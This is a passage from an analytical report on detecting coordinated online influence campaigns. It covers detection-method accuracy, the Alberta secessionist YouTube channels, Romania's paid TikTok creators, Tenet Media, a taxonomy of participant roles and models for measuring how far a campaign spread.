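Silva and colleagues tested eight versions of their method on nine campaigns that Twitter had attributed to six state actors. The best version multiplied the p-values for retweets, hashtags and links, then multiplied the results for all of an account's partners. Its mean AUC was about 0.75, so when a campaign account was paired with an ordinary one, it ranked the ordinary account as more suspicious about a quarter of the time.

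The results behind the mean varied widely between campaigns. The same version scored 1.00 for a Venezuelan campaign, 0.97 for the Cuban one, 0.67 for a Chinese one and 0.34 for an Iranian one. A score below 0.5 is worse than guessing, so in the Iranian case the ordinary accounts looked more coordinated than the campaign's. An analyst could not tell from an unlabelled set of posts which kind of campaign they were dealing with.

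These scores also exclude accounts with too little activity. Only 4,937 of the 9,822 campaign accounts in the nine datasets passed the filters. The filters also removed almost 97 per cent of the ordinary accounts, leaving 5,035. Campaign accounts therefore made up about half of the final mix, so these scores have the same weakness as the balanced tests of Ariyarathne and colleagues' detector.

Iannucci and colleagues compared 20 methods on 26 labelled datasets. Their four-trace method came first, with an average rank of 3.12, on a measure of how well a method leads an analyst to large clusters that belong to a campaign. It came second across all six measures. A much simpler method, which looked for accounts mentioning the same people at the same time, was close behind on the first measure and ahead overall. Counting the retweets that accounts had in common came last, with an average rank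 of 15.35. The new method's best cluster usually contained few outsiders but missed much of the campaign, so an analyst might find one part of a network and have to look for the rest.

Ranks and AUC depend on the labels being right, and outsiders cannot check the labels. A platform lists the accounts it linked to a campaign without saying which of them worked together. An ordinary account in the comparison group may belong to a campaign that nobody has found. The labels also come from campaigns that a platform caught, which may be easier to detect than those it missed. Most of the evidence comes from Twitter, so there is little reason to expect the same accuracy on Facebook pages or YouTube channels.

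Data is also harder to get than when researchers developed these methods. Schneider and colleagues warn that methods based on content or networks are becoming brittle as platforms restrict access and AI writes more convincing text. An analyst cannot build a reshare network without a list of who reshared each post. But captions, links, images and posting times on public pages are often still visible, and a spreadsheet is enough to compare a few dozen pages.

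### When AI changes the wording

Pacheco and colleagues foresaw in 2020 that organisers might use language models to paraphrase their posts, which would defeat matching of identical text. The researchers tracked hashtags because a rewritten post would probably still carry the tags needed to reach its audience. Anything else the organiser needs to keep would probably survive rewriting too, such as the website that earns the money, the source video or the claim itself.

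An analyst can search for repeated claims with software that groups sentences by meaning, but this matches more posts than a search for exact words. Thousands of sincere people may make the same complaint about immigration in different words, and the software would group them with the campaign. A repeated claim is stronger evidence of coordination when it contains something that only a common source would explain, such as the same invented poll result.

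Many campaigns still make exact matching worthwhile. The operators of the "Stolen Faces" network, for instance, reused captions and typos in 2026.

### Ordinary people coordinate too

Pacheco and colleagues say their method does not show whether coordination is authentic or what the people behind it intend. Their largest group of hashtag users was made up of accounts that posted through "Backfire Trump", an app that called for stricter gun control. Users of such an app may have authentic accounts and believe in what it posts for them. Share buttons on news websites can also fill in the same text for thousands of unconnected readers.

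Many coordinated accounts are not bots. Pacheco and colleagues could check bot scores in three of their cases, and in two of them most coordinated accounts had scores typical of humans. A coordinated group might be political party volunteers, paid staff working from a script, or a mixture.

Researchers can assume too much about intent even when every account belongs to a known campaign. *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reported strategic cooperation among 13 states, including Cuba with Venezuela and Russia with Iran, based on accounts that Twitter had linked to governments. It treated every interaction between two states' accounts as coordinated, but accounts that support allied governments may reply to one another just because they follow the same news. The Cuban accounts directed 6,649 interactions at other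 states' accounts, about 0.14 per cent of their 4.8 million tweets. Silva and colleagues cite later work by Pantè and others showing that suitable comparison accounts can change conclusions about supposed coordination.

Finding no coordination doesn't prove that an account is honest. The test compares accounts, so it can't detect an organiser who runs a single page, posts original videos and leaves the sharing to real people.

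### Twenty YouTube channels about Alberta

In *Slopaganda* (2026), Ross, Steel and colleagues used several of these tests on channels promoting Alberta's secession from Canada before a referendum scheduled for October 2026. DFRLab's *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada* (2025) had described similar YouTube channels, and YouTube suspended most of them during DFRLab's investigation.

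Ross and colleagues started with one channel, "Canadian Reporter", which the Canadian Press news agency had already documented. They searched YouTube for its video titles and found over 1,000 channels. They then compared the titles using Levenshtein distance, the number of single characters someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn one title into another. A common way to convert this into a similarity score is:

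similarity = 1 − (number of changes ÷ length of the longer title)

When Ross and colleagues mapped titles that appeared on several channels, they counted only those with a similarity of at least 0.90. Changing "Shocked" to "Stunned" in the invented title "Alberta Just Shocked Ottawa" replaces 4 of its 27 characters, giving a similarity of 0.85, which is too low to count as a match. The strict threshold avoids many coincidental matches, but it would miss a network that had AI rewrite each title.

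Thirty-five channels stood out. The researchers checked them by hand, removed any that seemed real or did not focus on secession, and kept 20. These had nearly 40 million views. The researchers transcribed 4,474 of their videos and looked for five signs of coordination:

| Sign | How they measured it | Likely innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Similar scripts | Cosine similarity of weighted words in the transcripts | Covering the same news |
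| Shared clips | Matching the sound of news footage, which found over 25,000 shared segments | Using the same press conference |
| Matching titles | Levenshtein similarity of at least 0.90 | Copying a successful channel |
| Matching introductions | Watching them | Few, if scripts are nearly identical |
| Repeated claims | Grouping about 300,000 claims by meaning | Holding the same opinions |

These signs overlap, because a shared clip adds the same words to two transcripts, and two channels reading one script will share both words and claims. The matching titles are partly a result of the method, since Ross and colleagues chose channels with titles like those of "Canadian Reporter". The matching introductions are the most convincing sign. Four human presenters on different channels gave almost the same speech, which would be very hard to explain if each had written their own.

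The clip count would be stronger evidence if compared with a count for genuine channels that cover the same politics. Even so, the five signs together are strong evidence that the channels worked from shared material. The channels also had a narrower vocabulary and more uniform video lengths and speaking speeds than six genuine secessionist channels.

Ross and colleagues could not say who was behind the channels or why. The following month, BTPM (2026), a public broadcaster in western New York, interviewed a CBC reporter whose team had found Dutch connections to at least three of the channels. Dutch News' *Dutch trio behind wave of fake Canadian propaganda videos* (2026) described the CBC's findings about three Dutch nationals linked to an online course on making money from anonymous YouTube channels. One admitted involvement and the other two denied it.

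The course raises the possibility that several people followed one teacher's template on channels they ran separately, as the Sri Lankan influencer's students did. None of the five signs can rule this out. The channels would be coordinated in the sense that they shared material, but they would not all have the same owner.

#### Devoted viewers or operated accounts?

The commenters are harder to judge. Ross and colleagues identified 11,463 accounts that had left at least three comments and commented on more than one of the 20 channels. Forty-three per cent of them commented on three or more. The most coordinated 1 per cent, about 115 accounts, commented on up to 13 channels and replied to new videos within minutes. They commented on the same videos about a hundred times as often as random groups of equally active accounts did.

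Ross and colleagues treat this as a further sign of coordination, but devoted viewers could produce much of the same pattern. Someone who watches one angry video about Ottawa is likely to be recommended others with nearly identical titles. A viewer who subscribes to several channels may comment on each new video as soon as a notification arrives. An account also needed only three comments across two channels to be included, and about 6,500 of the 11,463 accounts were active on just two channels.

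The comparison with equally active accounts does not establish whether these accounts act together, because equally active accounts may not share the same interests. People who care about Alberta's independence will comment on the same videos more often than people chosen at random. Commenters on the six genuine secessionist channels would be a better comparison. If they overlapped just as much, the overlap would be normal for this audience.

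The 1 per cent deserve more suspicion than the rest, because appearing on 13 channels and replying within minutes is unusual behaviour. Several further checks could separate operated accounts from keen viewers:

- whether many of the accounts were created within a few days of each other
- whether they comment around the clock, with no regular gap for sleep
- whether different accounts post the same unusual sentences
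- whether they follow a channel when it changes subject

The last check would be especially useful here because Ross and colleagues noticed channels in the wider network deleting their videos and switching to subjects such as true crime. A person who came for Alberta politics would probably lose interest, but an account hired to support the channel might keep commenting.

Only YouTube has some of this evidence. Ross and colleagues asked the company to give researchers comment times, account ages and posting patterns across channels, so that they could tell genuine engagement from coordinated activity. Until someone analyses that data, the fairest judgement is that most of the 11,463 were probably real viewers and a small number may have been run by operators.

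Pilaud and McCulloh (2025), in *Cross-Subreddit Behavior as Open-Source Indicators of Coordinated Influence*, studied 63 Reddit users who posted in both r/Sino and r/China, two opposed forums about China. They classed 42 of the users as unusually negative on some topics and suggested that this might be disruptive messaging. But people who go into an opposing forum to argue will often sound negative, and half of the 63 users had posted five times or fewer. Because the measure flagged two-thirds of the users, it does little to distinguish any accounts run by a campaign from the rest.

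Mistakes about such groups affect real people. In September, *Alberta's Referendum, Online* (Ross, Steel and colleagues, 2026) reported that YouTube had removed the channels. It also reported that Alberta's real independence movement often faced undeserved accusations of being a foreign creation. Publishing the 11,463 commenters as a bot network would have added thousands of people to those accused.

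## Telling organisers from people who joined in

Coordination tests can link accounts, but they don't show what role each person played. The busiest commenters on the Alberta channels, for example, may include devoted viewers, paid staff and people the staff persuaded to help. An analyst who wants to name an organiser has to tell these groups apart first.

Organisers are often hard to tell from ordinary people because the two groups can make and spread a campaign's material together. Researchers call the result participatory disinformation, and many of the ordinary people involved believe it. An older, related idea is participatory propaganda, which need not be false. *The Audience is the Amplifier* (Wanless and Berk, 2019) describes propagandists who push tailored messages through online communities, whose members then pass them on. The media scholar Gregory Asmolov, writing for Re: Russia,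 argues that online propaganda works because people help to create and promote it as well as consume it. He contrasts his version of the idea with theories that stress bots and big data.

Organisers benefit when real users spread their content. Chernobrov (2025), in *Participatory propaganda and the intentional (re)production of disinformation around international conflict*, notes that platforms find it harder to act against genuine users than against bots. People are also more likely to believe someone they know, and each share makes the original source harder to see.

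### Three mixtures of campaign and crowd

Three cases in Starbird, Arif and Wilson's *Disinformation as Collaborative Work* (2019) show how much the organisers' share of the work can vary. In the first, which the researchers call orchestrated, staff at Russia's Internet Research Agency ran more than 3,000 Twitter accounts using lists of topics from their supervisors. About 300 of the accounts posed as Black activists or white conservatives and drew 85 per cent of the retweets of the operation's English-language posts.

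Even the IRA joined conversations that real users had started. It did not tweet about #BlackLivesMatter until about 18 months after the movement began. It also retweeted one conservative influencer more than 1,140 times, and that person followed at least seven of its accounts. Starbird's team missed the IRA accounts at first. Shortly after the team published a paper on #BlackLivesMatter in 2017, a congressional committee released a list of IRA accounts, and the team recognised some that it had featured.

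The second case is the campaign against the White Helmets, the Syrian rescue volunteers, whom critics on Twitter accused of terrorism and of staging attacks. The critics outnumbered defenders by about 40 per cent and posted about three times as much. Most of the core critics seemed to be sincere activists, many from anti-war or pro-Palestinian causes. When somebody praised the White Helmets, a critic would quote the post and tag a list of allies, who then posted hostile replies. They knew the routine, so nobody had to give an order. Russian state media helped by interviewing and promoting some of the critics. Starbird and colleagues call this campaign cultivated, but they could not see private messages, so there may have been more direction than they found.

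In the third case, people on Twitter built conspiracy theories after mass shootings and terrorist attacks. After the 2016 attack on the Pulse nightclub in Orlando, several accounts argued over whether it was a hoax or a "false flag", meaning a real attack blamed on the wrong people, and settled on a false flag. Russian and Iranian state outlets were among the websites that fed such theories, but no outsider started each round. The researchers call this activity emergent. An analyst who assumed that every false story has an organiser would waste time looking for one here or wrongly accuse whoever posted most.

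These categories come from reading posts and mapping networks, so they depend on the researchers' judgement. Starbird and colleagues found each kind of activity in all three cases.

### Voters, influencers and the 2020 US election

In 2020, ordinary Americans supplied false stories as well as spreading them. Months before the presidential election, Donald Trump said that it would be rigged. His campaign invited supporters to join an "Army for Trump" and collect evidence of fraud, and many went to the polls looking for it. Three stories that spread on Twitter show who added what:

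| Claim | What ordinary people supplied | What influencers added | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone dumped ballots in Sonoma, California | Photographs that a source sent to partisan journalists | A story about thousands of unopened ballots | The county was discarding old envelopes from the 2018 election |
| Sharpie pens spoiled ballots in Arizona | Reports of ink bleeding through the paper | A plot against Trump voters | The ink did bleed, but machines rarely rejected these ballots, and officials counted any that they did |
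| Fraudsters voted under women's maiden names | Reports of old registrations still on the rolls | A call for others to check, and links to the "Stop the Steal" movement | No evidence emerged that anyone had done this |

Nobody planned the rumour about Sharpie pens. On election morning, a Chicago voter with few followers tweeted that a machine had trouble with his Sharpie-marked ballot, and got no reaction. That night a person in Arizona shared a video about the pens, claiming that officials had handed them out to cancel votes, and got almost 9,000 retweets. The next day a well-known conservative political operative repeated the claim. More than 80,000 tweets about it appeared in an hour and a half, and Trump's sons joined in.

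The person in Arizona deleted the posts after reading a correction on a local news site. This is good evidence that they were sincere, since someone working for a campaign would have little reason to delete posts that had succeeded. Influencers had more to gain. The political blogger who started the maiden-name story had 86,000 followers and gained nearly 30,000 more in about 13 hours.

In WPSU's *Crowdsourcing Reality*, a 2026 interview, Starbird compares this to improvised theatre, with influencers on a stage taking suggestions from the audience. She warns that audiences can also radicalise their influencers. She now often prefers the term "participatory propaganda", because many campaigns don't fit neatly under disinformation. She describes many participants as "unwitting but willing", and says others share a story because it suits their politics, even though they don't believe it.

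The 2020 election fraud stories fit the definition of participatory disinformation, but few of the people who spread them were unwitting amplifiers. Trump and his allies mostly spoke under their own names, so their supporters knew who was telling them to expect fraud, even though they were wrong about the ballots. Someone who shares a post from "Great British People" may be mistaken about who is behind it.

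### Four questions to ask about each person

An analyst can sort the people around a campaign by asking four questions:

1. Who published the material first?
2. Who gave instructions, and who received them?
3. Who was paid, and by whom?
4. Who knew the source, meaning who was behind the campaign?

An instruction here means a request to particular people, such as a message, a script or a list of topics. A public prompt such as "share if you agree" does not count, because everyone who answered it would then be classed as a recruit. Payment means money from the organiser or someone acting for them. Advertising income from a platform does not count, because the person earning it may have no link to the campaign.

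The answers give six roles:

| Role | Published first? | Instructions | Paid? | Knew the source? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Often | Gives them, or follows them knowingly | Often | Yes | IRA staff |
| Hired contributor | Often | Receives them | Yes | No | Paid creators in Romania |
| Recruit | Sometimes | Receives them | No | No | Americans who handed out fliers for the IRA |
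| Unwitting amplifier | No | None | No | No | A viewer who shares a "Great British People" video |
| Knowing amplifier | No | None | No | Yes | A viewer who shares it after learning who runs the page |
| Outside source | Yes | None | No | Usually not | The conservative whose posts the IRA retweeted |

Hired contributors and recruits are unwitting too, but they have dealt with the organiser or a go-between, so there may be messages or payment records. Someone who takes the money knowing who is behind the campaign and what it is for should be classed with the organisers.

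The table describes a person's part in one campaign at one time. Publishing first is the weakest sign of guilt, because campaigns often copy other people's work. What the person knew matters most and is hardest to establish, and there are degrees of knowledge. A person may know that a post is an advertisement but not who ordered it, or that a story is false but not where it came from.

### Romania's paid creators

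On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a little-known ultranationalist, won the first round of Romania's presidential election. The Constitutional Court annulled the vote on 6 December. By then the government had declassified documents about the campaign. One of them, the Ministry of Internal Affairs' *Information Note*, describes TikTok videos that promoted Georgescu without naming him.

About 130 accounts posted videos with hashtags such as #echilibrusiverticalitate ("balance and uprightness"). The creators followed a brief on the qualities of a good president, and an online marketplace paid them about 400 lei (€80) for every 20,000 followers. The accounts had about 8 million followers in total, so one post from each would have cost roughly €32,000. Most of the videos carried no advertising label.

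The name came from the comments under each video, many of which said that the ideal president was Georgescu. The ministry saw signs that some of these comments came from fake accounts made for the purpose. It concluded that most creators had not known which candidate they were helping. Many disowned the videos when they found out, but 51 accounts still had theirs up when the ministry wrote its note.

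Most of the creators were therefore hired contributors. They received instructions and payment to publish the videos but did not know whom the videos would help. Most did not tell their viewers they were being paid, so calling them only "unwitting" understates their responsibility. The 51 accounts are harder to classify, because some of their owners may have supported Georgescu, while others may not have followed the news.

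#### Who paid?

The ministry suspected that the company behind the order was fake. In December 2024 Snoop, a Romanian investigative outlet, pointed to a real advertising agency, Kensington Communication, and to the centre-right National Liberal Party (PNL) as its customer, according to Kroet's *Romanian centre-right party's TikTok campaign used for far-right win* (2024). Romania's tax authority had found that the PNL paid for the campaign, even though the party had its own candidate, Nicolae Ciucă.

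The agency says someone hijacked its work. It said the brief changed on the FameUp marketplace without its involvement, and it filed a criminal complaint (Spotmedia, *The company that carried out PNL's TikTok campaigns denies promoting Călin Georgescu*). bne IntelliNews' *Romanian liberals orchestrated Georgescu campaign funding, investigation reveals* gives the original hashtag as #echilibrusiseriozitate, "balance and seriousness". In November 2026 the agency again denied taking money to promote Georgescu and said the ministry had rushed its report (Codruț, 2026, *Kensington Communication spune că nu a luat bani*).

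The case is still open after two years. *Misterul campaniei PNL care l-a favorizat pe Călin Georgescu persistă* (Pușcaș, 2026) reports that prosecutors would not discuss their evidence or say whether they had suspects. The best available answer is that PNL money paid for the creators' campaign. If the agency is telling the truth, it organised that campaign and was then the victim of a separate one. Nobody has publicly established who changed the hashtag or who ran the suspicious comment accounts.

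The ministry also likened the campaign to a Russian one in Ukraine that paid small influencers to follow a brief. Truthdig's *Romanian Election Undone by TikTok* objects that the documents blamed Russia without evidence. The comparison is weak evidence of a Russian role, because ordinary advertisers do the same. Some commenters may also have been real Georgescu supporters who saw a chance to promote him. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate* (2024) found that his supporters coordinated through Telegram, and noted that such political coordination is not in itself illegal.

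#### Gifts and payments

Payment can be hard to define, as in a separate Romanian case. In October 2026, prosecutors sent the businessman Bogdan Peșchir to trial on 874 counts of corrupting voters (Pușcaș, 2026, *Finanțatorul lui Călin Georgescu pe TikTok, trimis în judecată*). They say he directed millions of euros to promoting the candidate Călin Georgescu on TikTok, partly through rewards during live broadcasts, while Georgescu declared no campaign spending. *Stenograme* (Buciu, 2026) describes the arrest request. Peșchir says he attached no political conditions to his gifts.

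Peșchir appears to have volunteered. Transcripts described in Mediafax's *„Le-am dat șah-mat la TikTok. Punem președinte nou”* (2026) show him offering money and ways to push supportive broadcasts up TikTok's rankings, and how news of his involvement reached Georgescu and the campaign's coordinator. If the prosecutors are right, he was an organiser even though nobody had hired him. Anyone he paid for promoting Georgescu was a hired contributor, or an organiser if they knew the whole plan, but someone who received an unconditional gift from him was neither.

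### Tenet Media

The Romanian creators read out someone else's ideas for small fees, whereas Tenet Media, a US company that published videos by right-wing commentators, paid people much more to give opinions that were largely their own. In September 2024, US prosecutors charged two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, over a scheme that secretly sent nearly $10 million to Tenet. The indictment alleges that Tenet's founders knew the money was Russian, while commentators were told it came from a European investor who did not exist. Several commentators, including Tim Pool, Dave Rubin and Benny Johnson, said they had been deceived. Prosecutors did not charge the commentators.

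On those facts the commentators were hired contributors. They published the videos and took the money, and the indictment supports their statement that they did not know its source. This classification is weakest on the second question, because commentators who had complete control over their videos received no instructions. The money may have bought more videos expressing views they already held. In that case, a viewer who agreed with them was agreeing with a real person's opinion, although neither the viewer nor the commentator knew who was paying for it.

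Evidence that a commentator knew the investor was a front would be a reason to place that person closer to the organisers. A very large fee from an unknown investor is a good reason to look for such evidence, but it does not prove that the commentator knew.

### People who know and share anyway

Some people spread false content without being deceived by it. Chernobrov conducted over 100 interviews with members of the Armenian and Azerbaijani diasporas about their use of social media during and after the 2020 Karabakh war. Most tried to check information before sharing it, but many admitted to sharing things they knew or suspected were false. One had spread a story about an invented event, and asked whether it mattered that it hadn't happened if it "may well have happened". Interviewees thought their side had to win the information war, or that the international media were biased against it.

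Chernobrov also cites surveys in several countries in which 17 to 29 per cent of social media users said they had shared news they believed at the time was false. Those figures include people who shared a story as a joke or to warn others, so they don't measure how many users knowingly help campaigns.

People can also learn who runs a page after sharing its posts. Suppose a woman shares three videos from "Great British People", and a friend then sends her the BBC's report that the operator is in Sri Lanka. If she replies "I don't care who runs it, he's right" and shares a fourth, she is a knowing amplifier of the fourth video but remains an unwitting amplifier of the first three. If she replies that the BBC is lying, she isn't a knowing amplifier, because she has heard the claim but doesn't accept it. The report's date alone doesn't show whether someone knew, because many people who share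 a post never see the article that exposes it.

### Is this just ordinary politics?

The main objection to the idea of participatory disinformation is that it can make normal political activity look sinister. People have long repeated slogans, passed on leaflets and argued for their side with poor evidence. Penney's *More than 'Slacktivism'* calls people who share political messages "citizen marketers" and treats sharing as a deliberate way of taking part in politics. The communication scholar Nathan Crick, quoted by Neuroscience News, says that people produce propaganda "sometimes unwittingly, but more often deliberately and eagerly". On this view, calling people who share such messages "unwitting" is condescending. A man who has opposed immigration for thirty years didn't get that opinion from a Facebook page, and calling him a campaign's tool wrongly credits the campaign with his views.

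*Disinformation as Collaborative Work* partly supports the critics. It calls the intelligence term "unwitting agents" problematic. The researchers also admit that they found it harder to see an operation as a problem when it spread progressive messages that they agreed with. Researchers with other politics would presumably have the same difficulty with messages they agreed with. An analyst can reduce this bias by asking somebody who shares the campaign's politics to check the labels.

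Starbird and colleagues suggest that platforms could judge posts by the campaign they belong to, instead of by whether each post is true or each account sincere. This also poses a risk to free speech, and they accept that platforms might remove or hide posts by sincere activists. By 2026 the free speech question had become a bitter political fight in the United States. Starbird told WPSU that Trump's allies had turned research like hers into a story about censorship, and that it was untrue that researchers had millions of tweets censored. She is a party to that dispute and has twice faced questioning in Washington.

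Defenders of the concept can reply that "unwitting" describes what people know about the source, not whether their opinions are their own. The man who has opposed immigration for thirty years can be sincere and still not know that a page is run from Sri Lanka, and he might object if he found out. The concept also doesn't imply that unwitting people are stupid. Starbird argues in *Nature* that disinformation also works on educated people and often borrows the language of critical thinking.

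This reply works when there is a hidden organiser. It is much weaker for Starbird's third case, in which people made up their own theories, and for the 2020 election, when the leading voices were public. The same problem arises with the young Russians who made pro-war TikToks around the letter "Z". *WarTok During Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (2026) says that the symbol activated an existing nationalist mood, and is cautious about calling the videos propaganda. In such cases an analyst can say that a claim is false, or that it helps a government, without describing the people who repeat it as part of an operation.

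### What each label needs

A label for a named person needs stronger evidence than a statement about a crowd. These are reasonable minimums:

| Label | Evidence that would justify it | Not enough by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Messages, account records or an admission that the person knowingly planned or ran the campaign | Posting first or most often |
| Hired contributor | An order, contract or payment for the posts, with no sign that the person knew the source | Wording that matches a script |
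| Recruit | A request from the organiser to that person, which they acted on | Attending an event that the campaign promoted |
| Unwitting amplifier | Proof of a campaign, and good reason to think that the person did not know of it | Agreeing with the campaign |
| Knowing amplifier | The person's own words accepting who is behind the campaign, followed by another share | A published exposé |
| Outside source | A copy of the material that is older than the campaign's first post | A claim to have made it |

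An analyst can rarely prove that a particular person didn't know where a post came from, but can say that most of the people who shared it probably didn't, if the organiser hid the source well and nobody had yet exposed it. When describing one person, the analyst should say only that they "shared the post", which is accurate and accuses them of nothing, until there is evidence that they were following instructions, were paid or knew the source.

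## Measuring how far real people carried a campaign

Once an analyst knows roughly who organised a campaign and who only joined in, they can ask how much the people who joined in added to its reach. Total likes and shares don't show this, because they mix operators, bought accounts, believers and people who came to argue. Spread, breakout and attention come closer to measuring it. Spread is how many views came from people passing a post on. Breakout is whether the campaign got beyond the places where its operators posted. Attention is how much of a public conversation the campaign's story took up.

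Researchers have done little of this measurement for AI-made material. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reviewed 86 articles and reports from 2019 to 2024 on the harms of generative AI to public information. More than a third warned that the technology could undermine democratic decisions, but only nine claimed to measure any impact.

### Spread: a simple model of sharing

A cascade is the tree of reshares that grows from one original post. The simplest model of a cascade assumes that every view leads, on average, to R further views through sharing:

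R = share rate × views per share

total views = first views ÷ (1 − R), if R is below 1

Suppose a seed account's post gets 10,000 first views, 2 per cent of views lead to a share, and each share brings 40 more views. R is 0.02 × 40, or 0.8. The first views produce 200 shares and so 8,000 new views. Those views produce 160 shares and 6,400 views, and each later round is a fifth smaller than the one before. The rounds add up to 50,000 views, including the first 10,000.

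| Share rate | R | Total views | Views that came through sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.40 | about 16,700 | 40% |
| 2% | 0.80 | 50,000 | 80% |
| 2.4% | 0.96 | 250,000 | 96% |

Between the last two rows, four extra shares per thousand views make the total five times as large. A prompt can therefore have a large effect even if very few people follow it. The last column always equals R, so the same figure for a real campaign gives a rough estimate of its R. Rally Forge reached about 91 per cent of its Facebook audience only through unaffiliated accounts, which would mean an R of about 0.9 if counts of people added up in the same way as counts of views.

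The same sensitivity makes forecasts poor. An analyst who counts 200 shares in the first 10,000 views measures a share rate of 2 per cent, but because of chance the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 1.7 to 2.3 per cent. At 40 views per share, total views could then be anywhere from about 32,000 to 111,000. Two posts with the same early numbers can therefore end up with very different totals even if they are of equal quality and the same people pushed them.

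#### Where the model breaks down

If R is 1 or more, the formula doesn't apply, because each round is at least as big as the last and the total grows without limit. Real cascades still stop, because they run out of people who haven't seen the post.

With an R of 0.96, a post also needs more than 50 rounds of sharing to get 90 per cent of its eventual views, and most posts go stale long before that. After ten rounds, the post with a 2.4 per cent share rate would have about 90,000 views and the one with a 2 per cent rate about 46,000, a difference of about two times instead of five.

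R also tends to fall as a post spreads, because the first viewers usually follow the page and like what it posts, while later viewers care less or have already seen the post. If the share rate fell from 2 to 1 per cent after the first round, the total would drop from 50,000 views to about 23,000.

Average views per share can hide large differences between shares. Suppose 199 of every 200 shares bring 20 views each, and the other, from an account with a large following, brings 4,000. The average is still about 40, but that one share brings half the views. A first round of 200 shares has more than a one in three chance of including no such account, and the cascade would then look as if R were 0.4. So an analyst should look for the few large accounts that shared a post before explaining its success by its wording.

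The biggest problem is that the model credits every new view to a share. Some of those views come from the platform's ranking system, which can also recommend a post because of its comments and likes.

### What coordinated accounts contributed

If a seed account wrote the post, every reshare traces back to the campaign, and the useful figure is how many views came through unaffiliated people. The campaign's effect is harder to measure when it pushes somebody else's post, as Russia's Internet Research Agency did when it retweeted a conservative influencer, because some of the resharing would have happened anyway.

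Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, offer two ways to judge the coordinated accounts' part. One starts from the reshare tree. It counts the ordinary accounts that reshared directly from a coordinated account, and compares that number with the most that the same number of accounts could have achieved from the best positions in the tree:

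ratio = ordinary accounts reached directly ÷ the most they could have reached

In a hypothetical cascade of 1,000 accounts, ten coordinated accounts draw 50 direct reshares, while ten accounts in the best positions would have drawn 500. The ratio of 0.1 measures how well placed the coordinated accounts were, not how much of the cascade they caused. That share is at least 5 per cent, since 50 of the 1,000 accounts reshared them directly.

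Di Marco and colleagues applied this to tweets from the month before the 2019 UK general election. They kept 4,116 cascades that had at least 15 accounts, including at least one coordinated account. The ratio was high mainly in small cascades. In larger ones it settled at about 0.1, so the coordinated accounts usually achieved about a tenth of what was possible.

That result suggests a weak effect, with some reservations. The researchers identified the coordinated accounts by their similar behaviour, so the group may include sincere party activists. They excluded cascades in which more than 4,000 accounts formed one connected tree, which are the posts people worry about most. They also counted only direct reshares. If a coordinated account gets one journalist to reshare a post, and 5,000 people then reshare it from the journalist, the count goes up by one. For campaigns that depend on unwitting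 amplifiers, that leaves out most of the spread.

The other method follows posts further by simulating their spread. Di Marco and colleagues took campaigns that Twitter had attributed to states and mapped who had retweeted whom. They simulated a post that started with the campaign's accounts. Each account that received the post had one chance to pass it to each of its past retweeters, with a 30 per cent probability of success. For comparison, they also simulated posts starting from the same number of random accounts, and from accounts in the most densely connected core of the network.

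The random accounts usually did worst. The campaign accounts often matched the core accounts, and did better in most of the Iranian campaigns and one from Ecuador. Russian, Chinese and Thai campaigns did less well against the core accounts. How well a campaign did was only weakly correlated with the number of accounts it ran (0.14, which could easily be chance), so position in the network probably mattered more than size.

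These simulations estimate how far a campaign's posts could have travelled, not how far they did. They treat every post as equally interesting and include no ranking system. The order of the three groups hardly changed when the researchers varied the probability that a follower passes on a post from 10 to 90 per cent, but real followers probably pass on far fewer than one post in ten. Di Marco and colleagues also built artificial cascades from the same networks, and most had high ratios, unlike the British ones. They suggest that the British activity was ineffective or that the detection method picked the wrong accounts.

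### Breakout: where a campaign got to

Most analysts can't see a reshare tree, but they can usually see where a story appeared. In 2020 Ben Nimmo, then at Graphika, built the Breakout Scale on that evidence. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* presents it as a way to compare operations using only data that anyone can observe and check from the moment of posting. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* explains that analysts don't have to measure whether the audience behaved differently. Nimmo later joined OpenAI, which rates the operations it finds on his scale.

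| Category | How far the operation got | OpenAI's rating of a 2026 case |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | "Tech and Tariffs", from China |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or one community on several | Iranian social media comments |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | A fake institute run from Russia (lower end) |
| Four | Beyond social media and into mainstream media | Iranian articles under false names |
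| Five | A politician, celebrity or other prominent person amplified it | "Dark Clark", from Russia |
| Six | It led to a policy response or other concrete action, or called for violence | None |

#### Campaigns that few real people picked up

"Tech and Tariffs" is one of two campaigns described in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). Its operators used ChatGPT to make cartoons and short comments against US tariffs, and accounts that appeared to be fake posted them on X. A connected group of accounts falsely claimed that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data. Most posts got little or no visible engagement, and OpenAI found no large genuine account that repeated the claim about stolen data.

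In the other campaign, "Data Center Bandwagon", operators posed as ordinary Americans and complained that data centres were pushing up electricity bills. They posted these complaints with links to real news stories about the issue. OpenAI did not give this campaign its own category but found no meaningful breakout. Many Americans were already worried about their bills, so an analyst who counted every post on the subject would have mistaken the existing debate for the campaign's effect.

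OpenAI had an interest in the case because the false data claims targeted it, but its finding that the campaign failed does not make the threat sound bigger.

Graphika's *The “OrdinAIry People” Who Couldn’t Steal Christmas* (2025) describes more than 500 Telegram accounts that posted pro-Russian replies in several languages directly in real communities. The accounts had AI-made personas, such as Americans living near the southern border. In December 2024, a channel about migration to the US posted a police video from Lima in which an officer dressed as the Grinch raided a drug den. Within minutes, the network had left 28 messages, many indignant about US policy. It also left 45 comments about the Israel-Hamas war and immigration under a skincare advertisement.

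Members complained about bots, and administrators deleted posts and banned accounts. A count of comments would have made those two posts look lively. The analyst should here count the replies from people outside the network and read them, because some may be complaints such as "where is the admin". Deletion causes the opposite error, because anyone who collected the posts a week later would have missed both the operation and the evidence that people had rejected it.

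*Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) reviewed nine operations and similarly found that AI had made campaigns faster and larger, but that visible engagement from real people remained limited. One of its cases, the Russian operation CopyCop, shows why the choice of measure matters. CopyCop set up more than 200 websites in 2025 and got minimal engagement on its posts, but VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, judged that it had achieved very high visibility. Both can be right, since people can see, repeat or argue about a story without engaging with the operation's own posts.

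#### Campaigns that reached the press

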